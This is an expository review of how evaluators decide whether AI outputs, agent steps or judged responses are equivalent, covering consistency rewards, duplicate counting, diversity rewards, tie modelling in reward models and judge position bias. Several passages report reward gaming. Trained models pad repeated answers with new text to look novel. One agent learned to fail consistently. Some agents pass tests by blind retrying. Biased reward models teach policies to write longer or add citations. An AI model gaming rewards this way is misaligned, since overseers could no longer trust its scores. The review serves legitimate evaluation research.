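The comparison always pairs steps by position. In one of the paper's examples, one run books a hotel and then a flight, another books the flight first, and both end with the same confirmation. The first two pairs count as contradictions and the last as equivalent, so D is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8, out of a possible 2.44 for three steps. The Gaia2 verifier would accept either order, unless one booking depended on the other.

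The researchers trained a small network to predict this divergence and used its predictions as a reward to make agents behave more consistently. After training, the agent's average final progress rose in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and its progress varied less from run to run in seven of them. In the eighth, variation increased, partly because of a task on which the agent had learned to fail more consistently. Its average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

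To check the labels, Abichandani and colleagues sorted pairs of tool calls by whether the tools and arguments matched:

| Pair of calls | Number of pairs | Judged equivalent | Judged contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The researchers rightly take this as evidence that GPT-4.1 can tell different calls apart. But a program that only compared the names and arguments as strings would produce almost the same table, so the results don't show that GPT-4.1 recognises calls with the same effect. The two ways of editing the settings file would fall in the last row, where the judge never found a match. Perhaps none of the 695 pairs had the same effect, since many sets of tools have little overlap. The test can't settle this because the researchers sorted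 the pairs by tool, not by what the calls did.

That row has no neutral labels, which is also suspicious. The researchers define a contradiction as a pair of incompatible actions. Booking a hotel and booking a flight are different but compatible, since a traveller usually needs both.

A person also labelled 30 pairs and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 29. GPT-4.1 had called only 15 of the 30 contradictory, and the paper does not say how many of those 15 involved different tools. Even if all 15 did and every verdict was right, an error rate of 18% on such pairs would still be possible, because at that rate a random sample of 15 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. Four other language models agreed with GPT-4.1 on 95% to 98% of pairs, but all five models may be following the same rule, that different tools mean different actions.

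Such false splits may do little damage in training, because an agent that learns to always use the same tool to edit files loses nothing if the tools are interchangeable. They matter more when an overseer uses the score to compare agents or to decide which runs a person should review, because an agent that achieves the same result in several ways will look unreliable.

### Merging equivalent steps

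*AGENTLENS*, by contrast, aims to recognise when different tools do the same job. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply it to software agents that fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified. AgentLens compares the steps that led to the patches, whereas PatchDiff compares the behaviour of the finished patches. It merges equivalent steps from several successful runs on the same task into a graph of known good ways to solve it. It then scores other runs by how well they fit the graph and how orderly they are.

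The program tries four rules in turn, and merges two steps as soon as one applies:

1. The contents of the steps are identical.
2. Both steps concern the same function, class or module.
3. Both read or edit the same file, and the line ranges overlap by at least 30%.
4. Both run terminal commands of the same kind, and the commands have more than half of their words in common. For example, grep and rg are both search programs, so searches for the same phrase can match.

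The third rule is not transitive. Lines 1–100 overlap with lines 51–150, which overlap with lines 101–200, but the first and last ranges share no lines. The graph can therefore depend on the order in which the program merges the runs. The researchers tested this on one task, using ten sets of four runs and six merge orders for each set. The order affected how well the scores separated successful from failed runs in three of the ten sets.

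The exact thresholds hardly matter. Changing the required overlap to 10% or 50% did not change the models' ranking, and even requiring complete overlap and identical wording left all 47 graphs unchanged. This suggests that partial matches, including those between different search programs, contributed little to the graphs in this dataset.

By this measure, 10.7% of 1,136 successful runs were "Lucky Passes", in which the agent's patch passed the tests despite a poor process, such as retrying blindly or never testing the fix. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Comparing only outcomes would treat these runs as equal to careful ones. That may be harmless when an agent is working on a copy of the code, but an agent that succeeds by trial and error is more dangerous where its errors can't be undone.

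Some of the low scores are false splits. Sahoo and colleagues class 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes as valid solutions that took a different route from those in the graph. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix, as a careful programmer would. But its steps matched only 11.3% of the reference, and it scored 37 out of 100. Leaving out these 15 runs lowers the share of Lucky Passes to 9.4%. Merging more successful runs into the graph would cover more of the valid routes but would also make the comparison more lenient, particularly if some of the added runs had succeeded by luck.

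## Duplicates: deciding whether an answer is new

An overseer that collects outputs has to decide whether each new one adds anything to those it already has. A company that asks a model for a thousand product ideas wants to know how many different ideas it got. A company that pays for bug reports doesn't want to pay twice for the same bug. Researchers also count distinct answers to measure how varied a model's outputs are, and some developers reward variety in training.

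Models often repeat themselves. For *NOVELTYBENCH* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times which car to buy in 2023, and it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while eight people each gave a different answer.

### What counts as a duplicate

Zhang and colleagues treat two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, two stories with the same plot are duplicates even if the characters have different names. The result can depend on which response the user sees first. Someone who has read a list of three museums benefits from a list of five that includes them, but would gain nothing from the shorter list after reading the longer one.

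What a user would find useful also depends on the request. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight types, each with its own standard:

| Type of request | Example | Two responses differ if they have |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | the largest Spanish-speaking country | (no useful difference) |
| Several correct answers | any Spanish-speaking country | different correct answers |
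| Random choice | roll a six-sided die | different outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | how many divisors 196 has | different solution strategies |
| Open-ended problem or design | a comfortable room that uses little energy | different solution strategies |
| Factual explanation | why Isaac Newton is famous | different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | a riddle | different creative elements, such as plot or genre |
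| Advice or opinion | a Mother's Day gift | different views |

One student might count the divisors of 196 by listing all nine. Another might write 196 as 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). An answer checker should treat these solutions as the same, but a teacher collecting methods should keep both. With jokes, the punchline matters more than the wording. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two jokes about programming are duplicates because both rely on the double meaning of "bug".

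Applying the same standard to every task can do harm. When Jain and colleagues used general instructions to vary the responses, models gave about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer, so at least one was wrong. More variety is not always better even for random choices. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die produce about eight different numbers on average, so a model that never repeats a number is not simulating the die accurately.

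### Words, embeddings, classifiers and judges

Counting shared words is the least compute-intensive way to find duplicates, but it would match "mass" in physics with "mass gatherings", which are unrelated, and miss "movies" and "cinema", which are nearly the same. Embeddings can recognise synonyms, but shared words and phrasing can still make two embeddings similar, which is why Hoche and colleagues measured high similarities between answers that contradicted each other.

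A developer can also train a classifier on pairs that people have labelled, or ask a language model to judge each pair. Jain and colleagues compared these methods on 105 pairs of responses from GPT-4o. Eleven people labelled each pair as the same or different, and the table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the majority verdict.

| Method | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Compression (repetitive text makes a smaller file) | 0.28 |
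| NoveltyBench's trained classifier | 0.60 |
| Shared words | 0.63 |
| Embeddings | 0.78 |
| Judges told the standard for the type of request | 0.90 to 0.94 |

The judges' lead is large, but the test favoured them. For two thirds of the pairs, the researchers had told GPT-4o to vary its responses as the taxonomy prescribes, and the judges then looked for that kind of variation. The comparison also didn't include a judge without the taxonomy, so it doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the taxonomy and how much from a stronger model. Li and colleagues did test judges without a separate standard for each type of request. On 100 pairs from NoveltyBench, GPT-4o and o1-mini agreed with the human labels less often than small trained classifiers did.

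A judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions define a match. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a judge to score from 1 to 5 how closely a guessed topic matched the true one. Their instructions gave "Movies" and "Cinema" as an example of a 4, and "Economic Inequality" and "Wealth Inequality" as an example of a 5. These instructions are good enough for scoring guesses. But a program that removed duplicates by deleting one topic from each pair scored 5 would keep both "Movies" and "Cinema", and would delete one of the two inequality topics, which an economist would want to keep apart.

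Long texts are harder to compare, because two stories can match in some ways and differ in others. *GENIE* (2026) therefore describes a measure of the same name that scores a story separately on plot, setting, perspective and other features. A language model answers the same questions about every story, such as where it takes place, and a judge compares the answers. A story gets a high score for setting if the answers about its setting differ from those for most other stories.

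To test this and other measures, the researchers had a model rewrite 100 stories, changing one feature at a time, and also paraphrase each story without changing its content. A good measure of content should give a different score when a feature changes but not when the story is only paraphrased. The table shows how much each measure's novelty score changed, as an effect size (the average change divided by the spread of the changes).

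| Measure | New plot | New setting | New perspective | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.01 | 1.08 | −0.19 | 1.25 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.03 |

NoveltyBench's classifier reacted more to a paraphrase than to any of these changes in content. Embedding distance changed more after a paraphrase than after a new plot, which left a story's average distance from the others unchanged at 0.34. The test favors GENIE because the researchers edited exactly the features it scores. It also puts NoveltyBench's classifier at a disadvantage, because the classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time. Two stories of about 500 words each exceed that limit, so it may have compared little more than their openings.

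### What errors do to a count

To build their classifier, Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses as equivalent or different. They used 1,000 to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model that classifies text. The classifier's AUROC was 0.81 on the other 100, which they kept for testing.

The paper reports the classifier's accuracy on the 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. Both report the same F1 score, 0.811, which combines precision and recall. On 100 pairs, that score is possible with 21 errors but not with 29, so 79% is probably correct. With so few pairs, the classifier's true accuracy could be from about 70% to 86%.

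The benchmark samples ten responses to a prompt and counts the distinct ones. Its program groups them by greedy clustering, much like programs that measure uncertainty. It compares each new response with one member of each existing group, so one wrong verdict can change the count.

Suppose the classifier gets 21% of comparisons wrong, at random and in both directions. If all ten responses are different, the tenth may be compared with up to nine others, and a single false merge is enough to keep it from being counted as new. The program will therefore find only 5.4 groups on average. If all ten are the same, false splits raise the average count from 1 to 2.1. A true range of 1 to 10 thus becomes a measured range of about 2 to 5. Averaging over more prompts makes the result more stable but doesn't remove this distortion.

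The real errors cannot be this random, because some of the benchmark's averages fall outside that range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct responses and Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74. The classifier presumably does better on near-copies and on answers with nothing in common than on the pairs in its test set, so a gap that large is probably real. But the difference between the two versions of Gemini 2.0, which scored 2.83 and 2.81, means very little.

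A high count does not mean that the responses are any good, so the benchmark also computes a score that gives no credit for repeats. If uᵢ is the quality of response i, from 1 to 10, the score for k responses is

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) · Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

where newᵢ is 1 if no earlier response was equivalent and 0 otherwise. The patience p, set to 0.8, is the probability that the user asks for another response after each one. Ten different perfect responses score 10, while one perfect response repeated ten times scores 2.2. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest count of the 20 models but a utility of only 2.81, less than GPT-4o's 3.27. A false merge is expensive here, because a good new response then earns nothing.

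### How far people agree

A classifier can't be more reliable than the labels it learns from, and people agree on some kinds of duplicate much more than on others. Jain and colleagues recruited 22 people. Half judged whether a user would find two responses meaningfully different, and the other half also saw the taxonomy's standard for that type of request. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, which suggests the taxonomy mostly matches what people already think.

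Within each group, two people agreed on about 90% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. People who judged without the taxonomy agreed 99% of the time on questions with one or several correct answers, but only 74% of the time on creative writing. A majority vote of eleven people hides much of this disagreement.

*GENIE* found something similar when four annotators compared 3,000 pairs of answers about stories, with two of them rating each pair on a four-point scale. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.59 overall. They agreed most about perspective (0.76), where the question is often just who tells the story, and much less about plot (0.44) and the relationships between characters (0.43).

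Neither study shows whether people agree on what makes two mathematical solutions the same. Jain and colleagues left out such problems because their annotators lacked the training. Li and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether two solutions used different strategies, then trained a classifier on its judgments. The classifier's 89% accuracy therefore measures agreement with another model rather than with mathematicians.

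### Rewarding answers for being new

Training on quality alone tends to make models repeat themselves, because the model learns to give whichever response scores best. To counter this, Li and colleagues developed DARLING, which rewards responses for being both good and different. The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a classifier sorts them into groups of equivalent responses. With n responses, the diversity of response i is

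Divᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ d(i, j), summed over the other responses j

where d(i, j) is 1 if the two responses are in different groups and 0 if they are in the same one. The reward is the quality score multiplied by the diversity, after scaling the diversity to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model writes four jokes, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If all four have a quality of 0.6, the "bug" jokes each receive a reward of 0.4 and the others 0.6. The average reward is 0.5, so training makes the "bug" jokes less likely. A "bug" joke would need a quality of 0.9 to receive the same reward as the others.

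Multiplying the scores also means that a wrong answer in mathematics gets a combined score of 0 however original it is, because its quality is 0.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 prompts from real users. The table shows NoveltyBench's count of distinct responses out of ten, and how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training | Distinct responses | Preferred by the judge |
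|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |

The third row is the fairest comparison because DARLING also drops a step that rescales each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, and dropping it improves ordinary training too. More than half of DARLING's quality gain over the second row comes from this change. The gain in variety comes mainly from the diversity reward, although it shrinks (to 3.35 distinct responses) if the rescaling stays.

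The classifier used in training and the one used to measure the result learned from the same 1,000 labelled pairs, so they may share blind spots. The mathematics results avoid this problem because a rule-based checker marked the answers. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 26.9% at the first attempt after training with DARLING, compared with 23.4% after training on correctness alone. With 128 attempts at each problem, it solved 61.0% at least once, compared with 53.4%. This is good evidence that the model learned to try different approaches, not just different wording.

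### Making repeated content look new

A model benefits when a verifier makes false merges (treating different answers as the same), but with a diversity reward it benefits from false splits (treating equivalent answers as different). If all eight responses recommend the same shop, the one that looks different gets the highest reward. A model could therefore increase its reward by adding irrelevant detail or changing the style without changing its answer.

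Rewarding a model for different wording can lead it to add text that doesn't help solve the problem. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with a measure of how many four-token sequences in a response appeared in none of the others. On mathematics problems, the model began to add text in other languages or remarks about the problem's difficulty. In one case, it followed its final answer with notes on what it had learned and a rating of how hard the problem was. It scored 22.5% on the first attempt, slightly worse than with no diversity reward.

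Rewarding embedding distance can fail less visibly. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) trained a model to write stories whose embeddings were far apart. The average distance rose from 0.174 to 0.230, but the stories became more alike in style. A measure of how evenly they covered three styles fell from 0.546 to 0.237.

Their own method, DivLM, instead rewards variety in genre, style, tone and names. Its safeguards include a quality threshold that a story must pass to earn any diversity reward, and a cap that stops the model from raising its reward by filling a story with names. Three people rated sets of stories for diversity on a five-point scale, and DivLM averaged 3.9, compared with 3.0 and 2.8 for two earlier methods. However, the reward doesn't compare plots. A model could retell one plot as a comedy and then as a tragedy, with new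 names each time, and earn most of the reward even though NoveltyBench's definition treats the stories as duplicates.

Li and colleagues do not report any exploitation of DARLING's trained classifier, but some of their examples look like a mild form of it. In one, the user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and told the model to leave out its reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B originally answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification despite that instruction. The researchers call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but a user who only wanted the name of a shop learns nothing from the second one.

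The same happened with requests for a random number and a random animal. In all three cases, the trained model gave three different answers in four attempts, where it had previously given only one, and it surrounded the repeated answer with new text. The added variety is real, but a classifier that mistook the new text for a new answer would count four answers instead of three. The paper does not report how the classifier judged these pairs. For short answers, a developer can check for this problem by removing the explanations and comparing only the answers.

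## Equal in quality: ties and pairwise reward models

Many requests have no single correct answer, so developers often show a judge two responses and ask which is better. They use the verdicts to rank models, to choose among a model's samples and to train reward models. A verdict of "tie" can mean three things. The responses may say the same thing in different words. They may say different things but be equally good, like two poems on different subjects. Or the judge may be unable to tell which is better, for example because both are long proofs it can't follow.

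An overseer should respond differently in each case. It can delete one of the paraphrases, keep both poems, and send the proofs to a better judge. But judges can seldom report which case applies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), for instance, the judge compares two summaries and answers A, B, or C for a tie. A judge that can't tell which summary is better still has to choose one of these letters.

Overseers comparing whole models can also easily mistake not knowing which is better for equality. A 90% chance of detecting a preference requires about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance from an even split (Lee, 2026, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*). If people prefer one model's responses 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the comparison needs about 730 votes. With 200 votes, it would more likely than not find no significant difference, even though people do prefer one model.

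Ties can also depend more on the question than on the models. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on responses from two anonymous models, 30% to 40% of votes are draws, and rating systems treat a draw as evidence that the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, while the gap between the models' ratings had little effect. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, draws included, by an average of 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system. Removing the same number of votes at random brought no improvement.

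### The Bradley–Terry model and its extensions

Most pairwise reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a strength λ, which is e raised to the power of its reward r:

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities that A wins and that B wins add up to 1, so a tie has no probability. If two responses are exactly equal, the model predicts that each will win half the time.

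Developers often discard ties, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Another common method, which Chatbot Arena has used, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, this breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions but can work well for estimating the strengths of the items compared, though not for predicting how often each outcome will occur.

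Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot perceive differences below some threshold and declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than that. Their formulas are

P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

where ν sets how common ties are. Davidson (1970) instead made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

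P(A beats B) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2ν√(λ_Aλ_B))

Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that equal responses tie half the time. With those values, the models predict these percentages:

| Strengths of A and B | Bradley–Terry: A wins, B wins | Rao–Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
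| 1 and 1 | 50, 50 | 25, 50, 25 | 25, 50, 25 |
| 4 and 1 | 80, 20 | 57, 35, 8 | 44, 44, 11 |
| 16 and 1 | 94, 6 | 84, 14, 2 | 64, 32, 4 |

When response A is four times as strong as response B, Davidson's model sets aside some probability for ties but keeps A's odds of beating B at four to one. In the Rao–Kupper model, those odds rise to more than seven to one because the threshold removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's.

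The Rao–Kupper threshold describes a judge who cannot tell which response is better, but neither model can distinguish this case from ties where the responses say the same thing or are equally good. Both models also use one value of ν for every question. The Chatbot Arena results suggest that ν should be higher for easy and objective questions, where two language models of quite different ability often give equally good answers.

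### What forced choices teach a reward model

If a judge has to choose between two equally good responses and does so at random, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns on average to give them the same reward. If the judge's choices lean one way, the reward model learns that bias. For example, if the judge picks the longer response 60% of the time, the rewards that best fit these choices favor it by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Since the responses are equally good, only features such as length and format can predict the choice, so the reward model learns to reward those features. It may then give the same bonus to a long response that is slightly worse than a short one, and a model trained on these rewards can increase its reward by writing more.

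Judges can favor one answer much more strongly than this, even when they can declare a tie. For *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) wrote 200 pairs of answers with the same content, adding source labels and other signs of citation to one answer in each pair. GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels alone had a strong effect, and extra length did not explain the preference. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to GPT-5.5's verdicts would give the cited version an advantage of at least 1.8, which corresponds to winning six comparisons out of seven.

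Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training on near-ties as if one response had clearly won. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to train a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. For each sentence in a translation dataset, they generated 32 translations, took the two with the closest quality scores, and labelled the higher-scoring one the winner. Adding these pairs to a set of clear preferences made the trained model's translations worse, and the same happened with summaries.

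When the researchers replaced the Bradley–Terry formula with either extension and labelled the close pairs as ties, the extra data no longer caused this damage. The near-ties seem to have weakened the training signal rather than trained the model into a bad habit, since the model stayed closer to its starting point when they were included. The researchers did not test whether the model had learned to prefer certain lengths or formats, which it is more likely to do when a judge with a consistent bias picks the winners.

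### reWordBench: changing the words but not the meaning

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested whether reward models keep their preferences when the wording changes. They started with RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and applied 28 kinds of rewrite:

- **Fixed templates** add things that should not matter, such as ten quotation marks on each side of a text, spaces around punctuation, a random web address, or "and true is true" five times over.
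- **Natural variations** include paraphrases, typos, a deleted word, letters from other alphabets that look the same, and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Rewrites for particular subjects** include shortening the variable names in a program, or adding the comment "bad" to every line of the better program and "good" to every line of the worse one.

A reward model passes if it still scores the better response higher after a rewrite. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy. Large models were about as fragile as small ones, and some of the more adversarial rewrites pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. The rewrites also changed the models' ranking. Among the seven that score one response at a time, the model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites.

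One rewrite exposed a flaw in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where the better response always put the final answer in a box and the worse one always put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from more than 95% to as little as 73%, so part of the reward models' original accuracy came from a preference for boxed answers.

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response and added a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. If people gave response y to prompt x a score of s, and y′ is the paraphrase, training minimises

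(RM(x, y) − s)² + α·(RM(x, y) − RM(x, y′))²

with α set to 10. Suppose people scored a response 4, and the reward model gives it 4.2 but gives the paraphrase 3.4. The first term is only 0.04, while the penalty is 10 × 0.8², or 6.4, so training mainly pulls the two scores together. The first term is still necessary, because a model that gave every response the same score would pay no penalty.

The penalty works much like labelling every paraphrase pair a tie. In the Rao–Kupper version of DPO, the loss on a tied pair also grows with the square of the reward gap when the gap is small.

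The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, before and after the rewrites, by two reward models that Wu and colleagues trained on the same data:

| Type of prompt | Standard, original | Standard, rewritten | With penalty, original | With penalty, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
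| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On hard chat prompts, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy roughly in half, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But about half of that improvement arises because the model with the penalty was less accurate before the rewrites. On safety prompts, the smaller drop is entirely due to this lower starting point, since the model with the penalty is less accurate both before and after the rewrites. The penalty improved accuracy on rewritten chat and reasoning prompts by a modest three to four points.

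Oddly, the penalty barely reduced the harm from paraphrases on hard chat prompts and slightly increased it on reasoning prompts, though it reduced the harm from other rewrites on both kinds of prompt. It may work by making the reward model less sensitive to surface features in general. Adding the paraphrases as training examples, with the same human scores, helped less.

The penalty also improved the responses that the reward model selected. Wu and colleagues used reward models with and without the penalty to choose the best of 64 responses, and also trained language models on the chosen responses. In both tests, a Llama-3-70B judge preferred the results from the reward model with the penalty, in up to 59% of comparisons. The same Llama model had written the training paraphrases, so the comparison is worth repeating with human judges.

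### When wording is part of the quality

The penalty is appropriate only when a response and its paraphrase deserve the same score, and often they don't. Rewording a joke can ruin the punchline. A paraphrased explanation for a frightened patient may be accurate but cold, and a paraphrased haiku may no longer have 17 syllables. If the training data contains many such pairs, a strong penalty trains the reward model to ignore something users asked for.

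Wu and colleagues recognise that a rewrite can justify a lower score, as when quotation marks around a response make its style worse. Because the rewrite affects both responses, they look mainly at whether the ranking changes. This works only if the rewrite harms both about equally. Deleting a random word, for example, might remove an adjective from one response but reverse the meaning of a sentence in the other by removing "not".

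For deletions and two other rewrites, the researchers required the embeddings of the old and new text to have a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold may be too low, since even contradictory answers can have very similar embeddings, so some of the changed rankings may have been correct. The result for the swapped formats is more reliable, because moving an answer out of a box doesn't change the mathematics.

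A developer could choose the rewrites to suit the task. A score for mathematical correctness should stay the same under nearly any rewording, but a score for poetry should perhaps stay the same only under invisible changes, such as a different character code for the same letter. Where both content and style matter, the developer could train a separate score for each and apply the penalty only to the content score.

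### Ties in best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a program samples several responses to one prompt, has a judge score each, and returns the one with the highest score. If several share the highest score, it picks one of them at random. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all 80 out of 100. The random choice then has an average quality of 0.74, although the best response has a quality of 0.90.

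In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores. As a result, 67% of pairs tied, compared with 16% under the reference scores that the paper used as its standard of quality. Choosing responses by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved.

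GPT-5 could often tell the tied responses apart when it saw them together. Landesberg gave it 7,000 pairs and asked which response was better, still allowing ties. The tie rate fell from 60% under separate scoring to 4%. Of these pairs, 3,662 had tied under separate scoring although the oracle preferred one response. On those, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality to 94.1% for the largest. Most of these ties therefore occurred because the separate scores were too coarse to show a difference that GPT-5 could detect.

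Another remedy is to average all the scores a judge could give, weighted by the probability the model has already assigned to each. Programs usually keep only the most likely score. Two responses may both have 7 as their most likely score, while one has a 30% chance of 8 and the other a 30% chance of 6. Their average scores are then 7.3 and 6.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average scores picked the better response 72% and 69% of the time, respectively.

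Breaking ties with an unrelated feature works less well. When Landesberg used response length to help adjust the scores, the adjustment broke many ties and slightly improved selection, but the share of pairs in the right order fell by 3.7 points.

Pairwise prompting can do worse than scoring each response separately. Comparing every pair among four responses takes six calls, or twelve if each pair is judged in both orders, while separate scoring takes four. In a stricter best-of-four test that accounted for the number of tokens, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate scoring.

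A judge that declares a tie on only 4% of pairs probably picks winners between some responses that are equally good. This does no harm in best-of-N selection, where either response will do. But if a developer trains a reward model on the same verdicts, those picks act like forced choices, and any consistent preference the judge has for length or citations becomes part of the reward.

### Order effects and flipped verdicts

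Many judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three models judge 1,120 pairs of responses in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

A common remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a flipped verdict as a tie, but this records ties that the judge never declared. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query. They used only pairs in which human assessors had put one passage in a higher category. The models had to choose one, and their choices flipped on 24% to 45% of pairs. Each of these flips would be a false tie, because one passage was better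 in every pair. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

A judge that flips isn't necessarily unsure, either. On about three quarters of the flipped pairs, the model gave a probability above 95% to the same position in the prompt in both orders, even though that meant choosing a different output each time.

Recording every flip as a tie also discards how strongly the judge leaned each way. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 40% chance when A comes second. The verdict flips, but the average is 65%, which favours A. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the probabilities of "A", "B" and "tie" over both orders and chooses the outcome with the highest total.

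Averaging the two orders helps most when the judge is less certain in one order than in the other. If the judge's choice changes with the order and it gives each choice more than 95%, the average must lie between 47.5% and 52.5%, which shows almost no preference. An overseer should then treat the pair as undecided and try another judge. With enough comparisons, it can also estimate the effect of order directly. Davidson and Beaver extended Davidson's model in 1977 to fit ties and order effects together, so that an advantage for the first position need not be mistaken for equality.

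### Calibrated ties and ties that hide differences

Deciding whether a judge's tie is correct requires knowing what the verdict should have been. Zhao and colleagues built pairs of three kinds for this purpose, and two people checked the pairs that differed in quality:

- In **equivalent pairs**, the answers differ only in their citations, so the judge should declare a tie.
- In **borderline pairs**, one answer is slightly more specific. At least one annotator called a tie on 96% of these pairs, so a judge that does the same is well calibrated.
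- In **pairs with a moderate gap**, both answers reach the right conclusion, but the one with citations omits or weakens a necessary step in its support. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 pairs, so a tie hides a real difference.

The researchers then tried five increasingly firm prompts telling judges to ignore citations. The strictest, meant as a stress test, stopped the judges from choosing worse answers because of their citations, but it also stopped them from detecting moderate gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash picked the complete answer only 11% to 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 2%. Nearly all of their other verdicts were ties.

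The judges began wrongly calling ties under the second-strictest prompt, which told them to put correctness first. Claude chose the complete answer on 71.5% of moderate-gap comparisons and DeepSeek on 79%, and both called the rest ties. On borderline pairs, the judges given this prompt called ties 96% to 100% of the time, much as people did. A developer who looked only at the overall tie rate could not tell the good ties from the bad ones. Testing the judges on obvious mistakes would not have revealed the problem either, because they still picked a correct answer over an incorrect one at least 93% of the time.

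Splitting the work into two calls largely solved this. The first call turns each answer into a record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations. The second compares the two records. Judges then picked the complete answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, at five to six times the cost. The first call does some of the judging because it identifies missing support, and its errors would carry over to the second. Still, the result shows that judges can ignore how citations look and still notice what an answer leaves out. A blanket instruction to disregard presentation did not achieve this.

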